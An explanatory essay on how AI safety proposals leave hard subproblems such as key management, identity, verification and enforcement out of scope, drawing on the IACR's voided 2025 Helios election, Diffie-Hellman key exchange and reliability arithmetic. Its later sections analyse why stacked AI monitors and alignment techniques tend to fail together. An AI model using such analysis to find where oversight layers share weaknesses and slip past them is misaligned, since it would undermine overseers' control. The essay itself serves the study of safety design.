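# Hard problems left out of scope in AI safety proposals

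## What it means to leave a problem out of scope

AI safety proposals are plans for making artificial intelligence, or its uses, less dangerous. They include research papers, technical standards, laws and company policies, and nearly all of them solve one part of a problem and leave another part to somebody else. A standard for labelling AI-made pictures, for instance, may specify the label's format in full but rely on someone else to protect the secret keys that make the label hard to forge. A proposal's headline claim is the result promised in its title, abstract or publicity. An excluded problem is a subproblem that the proposal does not try to solve, even though the headline claim depends on solving it. Excluding problems is normal and often sensible, but it can go wrong even when the solved part works exactly as designed, as happened in a small 2025 election unrelated to AI.

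The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is the learned society of academic cryptographers and runs the field's main conferences. Its members voted online for a month to fill seven posts, according to *WTF*, a report by the German technology site heise. They used Helios, a web-based system that encrypts each ballot, adds the ballots up while they are still encrypted, and lets outsiders check the sums. To decrypt the total, three trustees from the election committee each had to apply their own piece of a secret key. Two did, but the third had irretrievably lost theirs. On 21 November 2025, IACR (2025) told its members that it could not obtain the result, voided the election and started a new one, with the same candidates and electoral roll, to run until 20 December.

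Nobody had broken any cryptography. The encryption was good enough to keep out the people who owned the election.

### How one lost key stopped the count

Public-key cryptography gives each party two matching numbers. The owner publishes one, the public key, which anyone can use to lock a message. Only the other, the private key, can unlock the message, so the owner keeps it secret. Helios splits the private key among several people so that no single official can read the votes.

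Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain the arithmetic in *REACTIVE* (2024), a study of trustees in verifiable elections. Everyone agrees on a number system and a starting number g. Three trustees pick random secrets a, b and c and publish gᵃ, gᵇ and gᶜ. Raising g to a secret power is quick, but recovering the secret from the result is practically impossible when the numbers are large enough. Multiplying the three published numbers gives the election's public key, K = gᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ. The matching private key is a + b + c, which nobody ever computes.

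To encrypt a message m, a voter's computer picks a random number r and sends two values, gʳ and m × Kʳ. To recover m, the trustees divide the second value by Kʳ. Each trustee can supply one factor of Kʳ by raising gʳ to their own secret: (gʳ)ᵃ, (gʳ)ᵇ or (gʳ)ᶜ. Two trustees who pool their factors can only get m multiplied by the missing factor, from which they learn nothing useful. This prevented any two trustees from conspiring to read ballots, as the association wanted, but it was also the sole reason the count stopped.

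The weakness was already known. Benaloh and his co-authors had called this arrangement more fragile than giving one person the only key, because losing any single trustee's key prevents the tally. IACR (2024) announced that paper on its news page in June 2024, seventeen months before the failure. Carleton College's *Helios Cryptography*, a student project, had already explained that Helios lacked a threshold option, which would let some of the trustees produce the tally without the rest. On Security Cryptography Whatever's podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), Bernhard, who works on voting systems, said he was fairly sure that other programmers had built modified copies of Helios with that option.

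The association has now promised to move to a scheme in which any two of three trustees can decrypt, and to give trustees a written procedure. The usual method relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. Each trustee chooses a line that crosses an axis at their secret, and gives each of the other trustees one point on it. Benaloh and colleagues also describe a version that needs no extra mathematics, in which three trustees sit round a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on the left. Any two of them then hold all three keys.

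Both versions have drawbacks. Two trustees can now conspire to read the ballots, which the old rule prevented, and every extra copy of a key is one more thing to steal. The mathematical version also requires trustees to send each other their points over private channels that prove who is at the other end. Papers on such schemes routinely assume that these channels exist, but Benaloh and his co-authors point out that trustees in real elections seldom have the certified keys that would provide them. This repair for a lost key therefore depends on a separate problem, how trustees can verify each other's identity.

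### Signatures, certificates and revocation

Digital signatures are part of the usual answer. The owner of a private key uses it to compute a number from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number against the file. A successful check shows that someone signed the file with that private key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show who was holding the key.

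In the older kind of cryptography, two correspondents share one secret key and must both protect it. Lippert (2011), in *Keep it secret, keep it safe*, said that public-key systems don't solve this problem and leave you with four key management problems. One way to count them is that each correspondent must guard a private key and also make sure that the other's public key is genuine.

A certificate deals with the impostor. It is a statement, signed by a third party that both sides trust, that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or website. This third party, the certificate authority, must have some way to check who is asking for the certificate, and must protect a private key of its own. If a certified key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, or declare it no longer valid, but this helps only if the people or programs that rely on certificates check for revocations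 and act on them. Issuing certificates that expire soon reduces the dependence on revocation, because a thief has less time to use a stolen key. *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020), a draft for internet engineers, noted a trend towards such certificates.

Key management is the work of creating, storing, sharing, replacing and cancelling keys. Lea Kissner, a security engineer who helped create Google's authorization system, described cryptography on Twitter as "a tool for turning a whole swathe of problems into key management problems", and added that those problems are far harder than almost any cryptographer thinks. *When encryption works perfectly and still fails*, a Digital Seams blog post, quotes the remark alongside the case of Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser. In March 2025 Waltz accidentally added the journalist Jeffrey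 Goldberg to a Signal group chat about military action in Yemen. Signal's encryption is excellent, and the app delivered the messages securely to every member of the group, including Goldberg.

Others had reached Kissner's conclusion long before. The chapter *Key Management* in Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* calls key management the hardest part of cryptography in practice, and imagines two correspondents who have flawless algorithms but buy their keys from the eavesdropper. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson's survey of failures in retail banking systems, including cash machines, reported that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures rather than from the cryptographic attacks the designers had prepared for.

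Kissner's remark applies well beyond cryptography. A technical method seldom removes a difficulty, and more often moves it somewhere smaller and more convenient. That can be a large gain. The secrecy of the IACR's ballots depended on three small files, rather than on everyone who handles the box, as it does with paper ballots. But somebody still has to look after the files, and the people best at inventing the method may not be especially good at that. The difficulty that moves is also often one that nobody knows how to analyse. Schneier observed in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* that the areas of security that involve people, including key management, often defy analysis.

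Rules and tests also replace one question with another. A limit on computer chips replaces the question of who is building dangerous AI with the question of who has the chips. A safety test replaces the question of whether a model is dangerous with the questions of whether the testers brought out everything it can do and whether anyone will act on what they found. The new questions may well be easier, but they still need answers.

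### Scope statements and threat models

A scope statement defines what a proposal covers and what it leaves out. In a research paper it may appear under "limitations" or in a list of assumptions, and in a law it is often in the definitions, where it is easy to miss. Security engineers use a more exact version called a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for the people who draft the internet's technical standards, is the standard account. It gives a threat model the two purposes of identifying the threats that matter and explicitly ruling others out of scope.

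The internet threat model, for example, assumes that an attacker has almost complete control of the network and can read, delete, change or forge any message in transit. It also assumes that the computers at both ends are uncompromised, because protecting a conversation when the attacker controls one of them is extraordinarily difficult. That is an enormous assumption, but it let engineers work on securing the network, and anyone who reads the model knows that a protocol built on it offers little protection to someone whose laptop is infected.

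Without a scope boundary, no proposal could be finished, since a sufficiently determined attacker can defeat nearly any system. The word "secure" would also mean little. A voter told only that Helios is "secure" would not know that it keeps ballots secret from any two of three trustees but not from all three acting together, or that it produces a result only if nobody loses a key.

Rescorla and Korver therefore say that authors must state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", which are in scope and still succeed, and which the protocol stops. Authors must also write down the assumptions behind any check of identity. If they rely on another system for security, they must specify what protection it should provide and what properties the combination then has, rather than just name the system. They should also plainly describe the risk that remains for the user. Rescorla and Korver give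 the example of IPsec, a protocol for protecting internet traffic, which they call useless if someone has compromised the key management.

They had reason to insist, because earlier standards had handled security weakly or not at all. The original standard for sending email had no security section, and forging a sender's address was trivial. A later revision acknowledged that such mail is inherently insecure and openly left real security to digital signatures on the messages themselves. Other people had to handle the signing and the keys for it.

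A boundary can also be in the wrong place. The banks in Anderson's survey expected technically sophisticated attackers because they had taken their threat model, along with their cryptography, from the defence world. A boundary that was right at first may also go out of date. Rescorla and Korver warn that designers cannot count on a protected internal network, partly because protocols meant for closed settings often end up on the open internet. Arkko and Farrell proposed narrowing Rescorla and Korver's own assumption that computers are sound. A designer would then trust only the machine running the protocol, and would allow for the possibility that the other party is compromised or working against the user's interests.

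### Four kinds of AI proposal, and what they tend to leave out

Proposals for marking AI content aim to show people where a picture, recording or text came from. Some, such as the C2PA standard, attach a provenance record, which is signed data about the file's creation and edits. Others embed a watermark, which is a signal in the content itself that a detector can find later.

Compute governance works through hardware. Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical goods that a government can count, unlike ideas or copies of a program. Proposals range from reporting rules and export controls to devices inside the chip that would limit how its owner can use it.

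Model evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave, for example whether it could help someone break into computer networks. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In another, an AI assistant points out possible errors in a long program so a person can check them.

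These proposals have little technology in common, but they often leave out the same few problems. One is managing keys, which matters wherever a proposal relies on signatures, secret watermark detectors or locked chips. Another is establishing identity, because a certificate, a customer check at a cloud company or a licence is only as reliable as the knowledge of who is behind it. The IACR could take its voters from a membership roll, but no such roll exists for a scheme meant to cover everyone who posts pictures online.

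Verification means establishing whether someone did what they said, or what a rule requires. Even when a method makes checking possible, someone still has to do it. The Helios voting system publishes encrypted ballots so that outsiders can check the count, but a discussion on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever noted how few people have the knowledge, interest and time to do so. Enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach, which takes a body with the power to act. At the IACR, the election committee could, with the board's approval, void the vote and order another in the same announcement. When the parties are rival companies or states, a proposal may have to say where that power would come from, or else leave enforcement out of scope.

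## Telling a fair exclusion from offloading

A proposal that leaves enforcement to somebody else may be dividing the work sensibly, or it may be taking credit for work that nobody has done. Offloading is the second of these. A case counts as offloading only if it meets four conditions:

- The excluded problem is necessary to the headline claim, so the claim fails if the problem stays unsolved.
- The excluded problem is about as hard as the part the proposal solves, or harder.
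- The excluded problem has no owner, meaning no person or body that has accepted the task of solving it.
- The headline claim drops the condition. It promises the result outright, when the proposal delivers the result only if someone solves the rest.

A proposal counts as offloading only if all four conditions hold. One that meets only two may still be bad, but for a more ordinary reason, such as exaggeration or poor planning.

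### What each condition rules out

Requiring the problem to be necessary protects authors from complaints about things they never promised. A digital signature on a photograph can show that nobody has altered the file since someone signed it, but it can't show that the photographer didn't stage the scene. A company that promises only to reveal alterations doesn't have to address staging, but it does have to if it advertises the same signature as a way to know what really happened.

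The requirement that the excluded problem be hard rules out routine tasks. Every proposal leaves many things undone, and most of them are easy. Helios, for example, needs a list of eligible voters, which the IACR already had. Comparing difficulty takes judgement, and the people who solved one part are poorly placed to do it because they know the other part less well. The fairest evidence is what people knew at the time about whether others had tried and failed, and whether a working solution already existed. Much of the argument over plans for aligning AI is about this comparison, including the charge by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that most of them miss the hard part.

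Leaving a problem out of scope is offloading unless someone else has taken it on, as a carpenter takes on the door frame that a locksmith leaves alone. Proposing that regulators check compliance only suggests an owner, and the problem has none until a regulator accepts the job. It is still not offloading if the owner accepts the task and then fails. Three IACR trustees had agreed to keep the election key, and one of them lost a share of it, which was a bad accident in a fragile design.

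The last condition is the easiest for authors to skip, since meeting it usually takes only a clause. Rescorla and Korver's rule for internet standards puts exclusions in the document's security section, which works for engineers who read that section but does little for someone who sees only the title and abstract. A reasonable standard is that the clause should appear wherever the claim does. Often different people write the two. Engineers may list their exclusions carefully, and a marketing department or legislature may then announce the result without them. The charge of offloading then falls on whoever made the unconditional promise.

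### Exclusions that nobody wrote down

A stated exclusion is a problem that the proposal's text names as out of scope or as assumed solved. An unstated assumption is something the text relies on without naming it. Stating an exclusion is not a full defence, because an author can state it on page 30 and ignore it in the title. An unstated assumption does not prove offloading, because it may be something easy that a competent body already handles, such as the electricity supply.

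Leaving a problem unmentioned does harm when something goes wrong and nobody can say whose problem it was. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave an example in a 1976 paper on dividing large designs into parts. On the IBM 650, an early computer, a certain short program loop blew a fuse. The manual didn't mention this, but programmers found out. In at least one organisation, programmers had any time lost to a breakdown added to their booking, so those who had found a bug and wanted some quiet time to think would run the loop on purpose.

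Now suppose somebody requires the whole system not to blow fuses. The maintenance engineers can say that every programmer knew about the loop and should have avoided it, and the programmers can reply that nothing in the manual forbade it. Dijkstra argued that nobody can prove either side right or wrong, and that they can go on blaming each other until someone decides what the machine must do and what its users must do. He would have changed the hardware, because there were far fewer machines to fix than programs, but he regretted that managers often chose the opposite. Assigning the problem to the side with fewer things to fix is a useful rule for excluded problems generally.

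In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) wrote that many AI policy proposals he had met would have a developer build a system, test it for safety, and then either release it or send it back for more work. These proposals seemed to him to assume, without saying so, that tests on a finished system reliably predict how it will behave in use, which he called an unsolved problem, and that serious harm comes only after release. He said that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals, that he judged how common they were mainly from conversations, posts and presentations, and that such rules might work well in combination with others. He also said he would not discuss whether anyone could put the policies into practice. This exclusion is harmless because his claim that the model is inadequate doesn't depend on whether the policies are practical.

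### Dividing a problem so that the parts fit together

Offloading resembles a legitimate practice that Dijkstra called the separation of concerns. In *On the role of scientific thought*, Dijkstra (1974) recommended studying one aspect of a subject in isolation while remembering that it is only one. A programmer can ask whether a program is correct on one day, and whether it is fast or desirable on others. Focusing in this way, he wrote, "does not mean ignoring the other aspects". His reasons were practical, since people have limited mental capacity and time, and they get nowhere by working on everything at once.

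By 1976 Dijkstra was also asking which concerns to separate and how to recombine them. His model was a mathematical proof in two parts, one that derives a theorem from a lemma and another that proves the lemma. A reader can check either part while ignoring the other, and a mathematician can replace a clumsy proof of the lemma without changing the rest. Both depend on writing the lemma down. Dijkstra compared a design whose parts have no stated properties to a mathematical theory with proofs but no theorems.

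He illustrated the problem with a small program for finding the remainder when one whole number, c, is divided by another, d. The program was supposed to finish with the right remainder whenever c was at least zero and d was greater than zero, but he deliberately put a bug in it. Many programmers would see the program as three pieces that run one after another. Nobody could say which piece was wrong, because no one had specified what each piece should achieve, and changing either the second or the third would fix the bug. Once he gave each piece a starting condition and a result, the bug was clearly in the second.

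Computer scientists have extended this way of working to components that run side by side, and call it assume-guarantee reasoning. The basic statement is

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

which means that component M guarantees G as long as its environment satisfies the assumption A. Nothing follows about G until somebody shows that A is true. In the simplest case a second component, N, makes A true without assuming anything itself:

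⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ N ⟨A⟩ together give ⟨true⟩ M ∥ N ⟨G⟩

The symbol ∥ means that the two run together, and "true" means that no assumption is left. The combined system guarantees G outright.

In these terms, offloading happens when a paper proves ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and its abstract claims G, although nobody supplies N and A is at least as hard to bring about as M was to build. The proof is still a real result, and it is especially useful to anybody thinking of building N, because it specifies exactly what N has to do.

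When two components are each guaranteed to work only if the other does, the two guarantees do not generally add up to an unconditional one. Suppose two officials each promise to sign a document eventually, provided the other eventually signs. If both wait for the other to go first, nobody signs, yet neither has broken a promise. Some versions of this circular reasoning do work for promises that something bad will never happen, where neither side can be the first to break the rule, but they need a separate argument to justify them. A developer that counts on a regulator to catch bad safety tests, and a regulator that counts on the developer to run good ones, could be in the officials' position. Each could name the other as the problem's owner when neither had taken it on.

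### Leaving a feature out and assuming something false

Philosophers have had a similar argument for decades about how much of the real world a theory of ethics or justice may ignore. The most useful distinction here is the one the British philosopher Onora O'Neill drew between abstraction and idealisation. Abstraction leaves a feature out of the description, so that the argument doesn't depend on it either way. Idealisation assumes something false, and usually flattering, such as that people are fully rational or independent of one another.

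An election protocol abstracts from the trustees' names, since the arithmetic works whoever they are. It idealises if it assumes that trustees never lose their keys. You can tell the two apart by putting the missing feature back and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Adding the names to the IACR's election changes nothing, but if a trustee loses a key, there is no result. Critics have called the distinction flimsy, because one can redescribe leaving a feature out as asserting that it is absent. That may be a fair objection to the logic, but the check still works in practice.

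Idealisation isn't necessarily offloading. The internet threat model idealises by assuming that the computers at both ends are uncompromised, but the assumption is explicit.

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) openly adopts the best-known idealisation in political philosophy, that everybody acts justly and does their part to uphold just institutions. Rawls called this strict compliance and worked out principles for a society that meets it. He set aside most of the theory of partial compliance, which covers matters such as punishment and resistance to unjust governments, though he said plainly that these were the pressing and urgent problems. He defended starting with the ideal case because he thought it gave the only basis for a systematic grasp of the others.

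Mills (2005), in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, replied that the later work tends not to happen. Building on O'Neill, he accepted that every theory has to simplify, but he objected to relying on idealisation that excludes or marginalises the actual world, so that a theory of justice barely covers racial or sexual oppression. Those who have suffered least from oppression then find the theory most natural. *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* describes a related worry, that the picture of society that such theories assume can make important structural injustices less visible.

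Rawls's exclusion meets the four conditions fairly well. He said that his claim assumed compliance, and a theory of what justice requires in a compliant society can be true without a theory of punishment. Mills's complaint is harder to answer when aimed at a whole field. Each author can honestly state the same exclusion and leave the problem to later work, and after thirty years nobody may have taken it on. The field has then offloaded the problem, even though no single paper did. The same could easily happen in AI safety if every paper on a monitoring method lists "assumes cooperative developers" among its limitations.

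People who call a theory too ideal don't always mean that it assumes full compliance. Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* separates disputes over compliance from disputes over whether a theory is utopian or realistic, and over whether it describes a final goal or the steps towards one. A proposal that deals with compliance can therefore still offload other problems. For instance, a plan for an international AI treaty might deal thoroughly with cheating but not explain how to get anyone to sign.

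*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three co-authors, makes a complaint like Mills's about research on fair machine learning. It lists several traps for researchers, including the framing trap, which is the failure to model the whole system over which a social standard, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. For example, some courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Researchers may make the scores fair by some statistical measure, but judges decide how to use them and may follow them for some defendants and overrule them for others, which can make detention unfair.

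The framing trap is a mistake about where the system ends. It meets the first condition for offloading, that the excluded part is necessary, and often the last, because people go on to call the software fair. But offloading also requires that the excluded part be hard and that nobody be looking after it. Researchers can fall into the framing trap innocently, and even where a competent body, such as an appeal court, already oversees judges.

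### The case for partial remedies

The best argument for excluding problems is that a partial remedy can be worth having on its own and can make the remaining problem worth working on, and that specialists do less harm when they stay within their competence. A cryptographer's two pages on how governments should enforce a treaty may be worse than openly leaving the subject out, because readers may think the matter is settled.

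The economist Harold Demsetz gave this defence its best-known phrase, the "nirvana approach". In a 1969 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length, he used it to attack the habit of comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one and concluding that the existing one is inefficient. He argued that the right comparison is between alternatives that could really exist, all of them flawed. By that standard, someone who objects that some forgers will get round a scheme for labelling AI pictures has to show that another available scheme, or no scheme, would do better.

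Demsetz is right, and his argument would defeat any definition of offloading that had only the first three conditions, because nearly every useful measure against a large danger leaves something necessary, difficult and unowned. The fourth condition answers him by comparing the proposal with what its own authors or promoters said it would do, rather than with a perfect solution. Someone who says "this will catch careless forgers, and we don't know how to catch careful ones" is not offloading, however much remains unsolved. How much such a measure is worth is a separate question, which depends on how much harm the unsolved part still allows.

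His argument also weakens the case for some of the proposals it seems to protect. Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged several fallacies, including "the people could be different". Conversable Economist points out that economists who find a market failure often prescribe a tax or a subsidy as though it would work in practice just as it does in the model, when self-interested legislators have to pass it and self-interested regulators have to run it. A safety proposal that assumes diligent key-holders and fearless inspectors makes the same mistake of comparing today's flawed institutions with imaginary ones.

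The nirvana approach is evidently difficult to avoid. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accused Demsetz of taking it himself in his well-known paper on the origins of private property, two years before he condemned it. According to Cole, Demsetz purported to compare institutions but analysed only one.

### A hard case: Diffie and Hellman's public file

The founding paper of public-key cryptography is a good test because it left out a problem that engineers have been working on ever since. Before 1976, two people who wanted to communicate in secret first had to share a key through a safe channel, such as a courier or registered mail. A network of n people has (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 users need 499,500 keys. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) showed how two people could agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listened to everything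 they sent.

The method uses the same one-way arithmetic as Helios. Everyone knows a prime number q and a starting number g, and keeps only remainders after dividing by q. Take q = 23 and g = 5, which are far too small for real use. Alice picks the secret number 6 and publishes the remainder of 5⁶, 8. Bob picks 15 and publishes the remainder of 5¹⁵, 19. Alice raises Bob's 19 to the power 6, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 15, and both get the remainder 2, their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 8 and 19 but neither secret. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with numbers 200 binary digits long, each user needs at most 400 multiplications per step, while an eavesdropper using the best method then known needs about 10³⁰ operations.

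But suppose the person on the line can also send messages. This impostor picks 13, works out the remainder of 5¹³, which is 21, and sends it to Alice as Bob's number and to Bob as Alice's. Alice now computes the key 18 and Bob computes 7. The impostor can compute both, so Alice has a secure connection to the impostor instead of Bob, and the impostor can read each message, lock it again with the other key and pass it on.

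Diffie and Hellman proposed that users place their public numbers in a public file beside their names and addresses. By appearing in person once, each user could then prove their identity to many others. They counted this as an advantage over a rival scheme by Ralph Merkle, in which the two parties had to verify each other by other means. For a companion system, they called it "crucial" to protect the file of public keys from unauthorised changes. They expected this to be fairly easy, because the file needn't be secret and would change so seldom that elaborate precautions would be practical.

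Two facts suggest that this was offloading. The excluded problem certainly had to be solved, since the paper's own account of threats includes people who inject false messages. Nobody had taken responsibility for solving it either, because the paper described what the public file should do, but no organisation had agreed to run one.

It is less clear which problem was harder. *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem* (Kohnfelder, 1978), an MIT undergraduate thesis, was an early sign that keeping a directory of keys was more than clerical work, even though inventing the key exchange looks like the greater feat. An enemy who subverted the directory could hand out false keys and impersonate anybody in the system. Kohnfelder imagined one directory serving all the world's diplomats and asked who could reliably operate it.

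Kohnfelder's answer was to have the keeper of the file sign a certificate for each user. Users could then show their certificates to one another without consulting the file every time. He acknowledged that certificates left the keeper with exactly as much power to do damage as before and made a stolen key harder to cancel. The keeper can replace an entry in a live directory, but nobody can recall all the copies of a certificate once they have spread. He compared the problem to that of lost credit cards and suggested circulating lists of bad certificates, giving certificates expiry dates, or checking with the keeper when a message looked suspicious.

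More developed certificates of this kind are now widely used. Van Oorschot explains in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* that web browsers come with the certificate authorities' own public keys built in. This is an odd outcome for Diffie, who had disliked central key distribution from the start and thought cryptography should reduce the number of parties one has to trust. Judging by what came afterwards, the excluded problem was at least as hard as the one they solved. That was much harder to see in 1976, because nobody had yet tried to run such a file on a large scale.

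The abstract accurately describes systems that "minimize the need for secure key distribution channels", but in the body of the paper Diffie and Hellman propose that two parties "communicating solely over a public channel" can create a secure connection. Taken literally, that omits the condition that users register their keys in person, which is not communication over a public channel. The paper states the requirement to protect the file on the next page. On balance, this was a fair, stated exclusion with one careless sentence. A company that had sold the key exchange alone in 1980 as protection against anybody on the line would have been offloading, even though the mathematics was the same.

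Demsetz's comparison also favours Diffie and Hellman. The real alternative to their scheme was a courier delivering a separate secret to every pair of users. For 1,000 users, their scheme replaced 499,500 secrets with 1,000 public entries, which had to be genuine but could be read by the enemy. The remaining problem was much smaller, even if it was harder than they thought.

The verdict on the 1976 paper shouldn't depend on whether someone else later found an answer, as a student did by proposing certificates in a thesis. We should judge the honesty of Diffie and Hellman's claim by what they said and what they could have known when they said it. Later events are still evidence about how hard the problem was, and they change what later authors may reasonably exclude. A protocol designer who now writes "obtain the other party's key from a certificate" is relying on organisations that have accepted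 the job of checking names against keys. Those organisations haven't accepted the job of making every program check for cancelled certificates, so a designer who needs prompt revocation still has to say who will do that.

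## How much one unsolved part costs the whole

Even when authors state an exclusion honestly, readers still have to decide how much the solved parts are worth. People often argue that they are worth very little, because the goal needs every part of the system to work and one part is unsolved. The first premise to check is that the goal needs every part, since many systems still work after losing one. Where that premise is true, simple arithmetic shows how much the solved parts are worth.

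### When every part has to work

Engineers call this a series system, after the electric circuit in which one broken component stops the current. If the parts work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that the whole system works is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The US Department of Defense's reliability handbook traces this kind of model to the German team that built the V-1 missile in the Second World War. The formula assumes that the first failure stops the whole system and that the parts fail independently, so whether one part fails doesn't affect the probability that another will. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, lists both assumptions.

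Suppose a scheme has four parts that each work with probability 0.9, and an excluded part that works with probability 0.2. The whole scheme works with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.13. Improving the four parts to 0.99, which cuts each one's failure rate tenfold, raises this only to about 0.19. Improving only the excluded part, to 0.5, raises it to about 0.33.

Perfecting the other four parts would give a reliability of 0.2, because a series system can't be more reliable than its weakest part. That limit holds even if the failures aren't independent, since dependence only affects how far below it the system falls. For instance, if one competent organisation runs everything, the parts may tend to succeed together, and the system's reliability would then be between 0.13 and 0.2.

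The argument is weaker as advice about what to work on. Near the starting point, an extra percentage point on the excluded part is worth 4.5 times as much as a point on any of the others (0.9 divided by 0.2). But it may take far more than 4.5 times as much work, and researchers often exclude a problem because they have no idea how to make progress on it. Improving the other parts also becomes more valuable if somebody later solves the excluded part completely. Four parts at 0.9 would then give 0.66 and four at 0.99 would give 0.96, so the same improvement would add 0.30 instead of 0.06. Progress on the other parts therefore adds little until somebody solves the excluded one, so the important question is whether anybody is trying to.

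*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI governance by listing the obstacle that each common proposal leaves in place. For instance, it judges research on making advanced AI safe by design insufficient by itself, because even successful research would leave the competitive pressure to build such AI first. It presents these judgments as assessments rather than proofs. It also mentions the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been less effective because it has no verification regime. If verification were strictly in series with the treaty's other parts, the treaty would be worth nothing, which is a much stronger claim than that it is less effective. The product formula suits goals that a system either meets or misses, but many goals can be partly met.

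### When any one part is enough

In a parallel system, the parts are separate layers and any one of them is enough. The system fails only if every layer fails, so the chance that it works is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If three independent layers each work with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Adding a fourth layer at 0.2, as weak as the excluded part in the earlier example, raises that chance to 0.9, whereas adding the same part to a series system would sharply lower the chance of success.

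AI developers increasingly rely on this model, which they call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples, and show how much the protection depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if their failures are independent, but a one in ten chance if they always fail together.

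Most real cases are somewhere in between, because layers share some causes of failure. Suppose that one time in five a single event, such as the theft of a key they all use, defeats all three layers in the earlier example. The rest of the time, each layer fails independently with probability 0.375. Each layer still works half the time overall, but the chance that at least one works drops from 0.875 to about 0.76. Adding more such layers can't raise it above 0.8. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for stacking safeguards on generative AI, proves more generally that extra layers cannot certify a chance of total failure below the chance of the shared cause, so getting below that limit requires making the shared cause rarer.

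Dung and Mai looked for shared causes of failure among seven techniques for aligning AI. The three that are easiest to add to current training methods share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning rather than experiment, and they call them exploratory.

Experiments in related settings have found that errors tend to coincide. Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how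 pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

Kohli measured the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. People disagreed about many of the sentences too, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes just a minority opinion, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

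Using models from different developers probably helps, though less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. Multiplying the failure rates of several AI monitors therefore probably overstates their protection considerably.

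### Telling which model fits

A reader can tell which model fits a proposal by supposing that one part fails completely while the others work perfectly, then checking whether the main claim is still true. The answer can depend on the claim. The IACR needed keys from all three of its trustees to produce an election result, so the trustees were in series for that purpose. They were layers for secrecy, because one honest trustee was enough to keep the ballots secret.

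Suppose each trustee keeps their key safe with probability 0.98. The old rule then yields a result with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94. The new rule, under which any two trustees are enough, is what NIST calls an "r out of n" system, and it yields a result with probability 0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02, or about 0.999. But the new rule also weakens secrecy. If each trustee is honest with probability 0.98, the chance that dishonest trustees can read the ballots rises from 8 in a million to about 1,200 in a million. This probably understates the risk, because it assumes that trustees are dishonest independently of one another, and conspirators usually aren't.

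Many proposals combine parts that must all work with groups of layers in which only one has to work. You can calculate the chance that such a proposal succeeds by treating each group of layers as a single part. If there are three independent ways of detecting a treaty breach, and each works with probability 0.5, the probability that at least one works is 0.875. If one body then has to act on what they find, and does so with probability 0.2, the probability that the whole plan works is 0.175. Plans that verify an AI treaty through six layers of checks still need somebody to respond to a breach, however good the layers are.

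Attackers complicate this because they choose where to attack. Three checks on one route are layers, since an attacker has to get past them all, but if each check guards a different route, they are in series for the defender, because one failure is enough to let an attacker in. If attackers can find out which route is weakest, an average success rate will also overstate how well the defence works.

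### When a failing scheme is worse than none

A failed scheme can leave people worse off than when they started if they trusted it and gave up other precautions. For example, a newspaper editor who used to phone photographers to check their pictures may stop once the pictures arrive with a green tick. This harm is missing from the arithmetic so far, in which failure only returns people to the starting point.

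Let B be the benefit if the scheme works, H the harm if people trust it and it fails, and p the chance that it works. The expected gain from adopting it is pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive only when

p > H / (B + H)

Pauker and Kassirer used this reasoning in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) to decide when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease.

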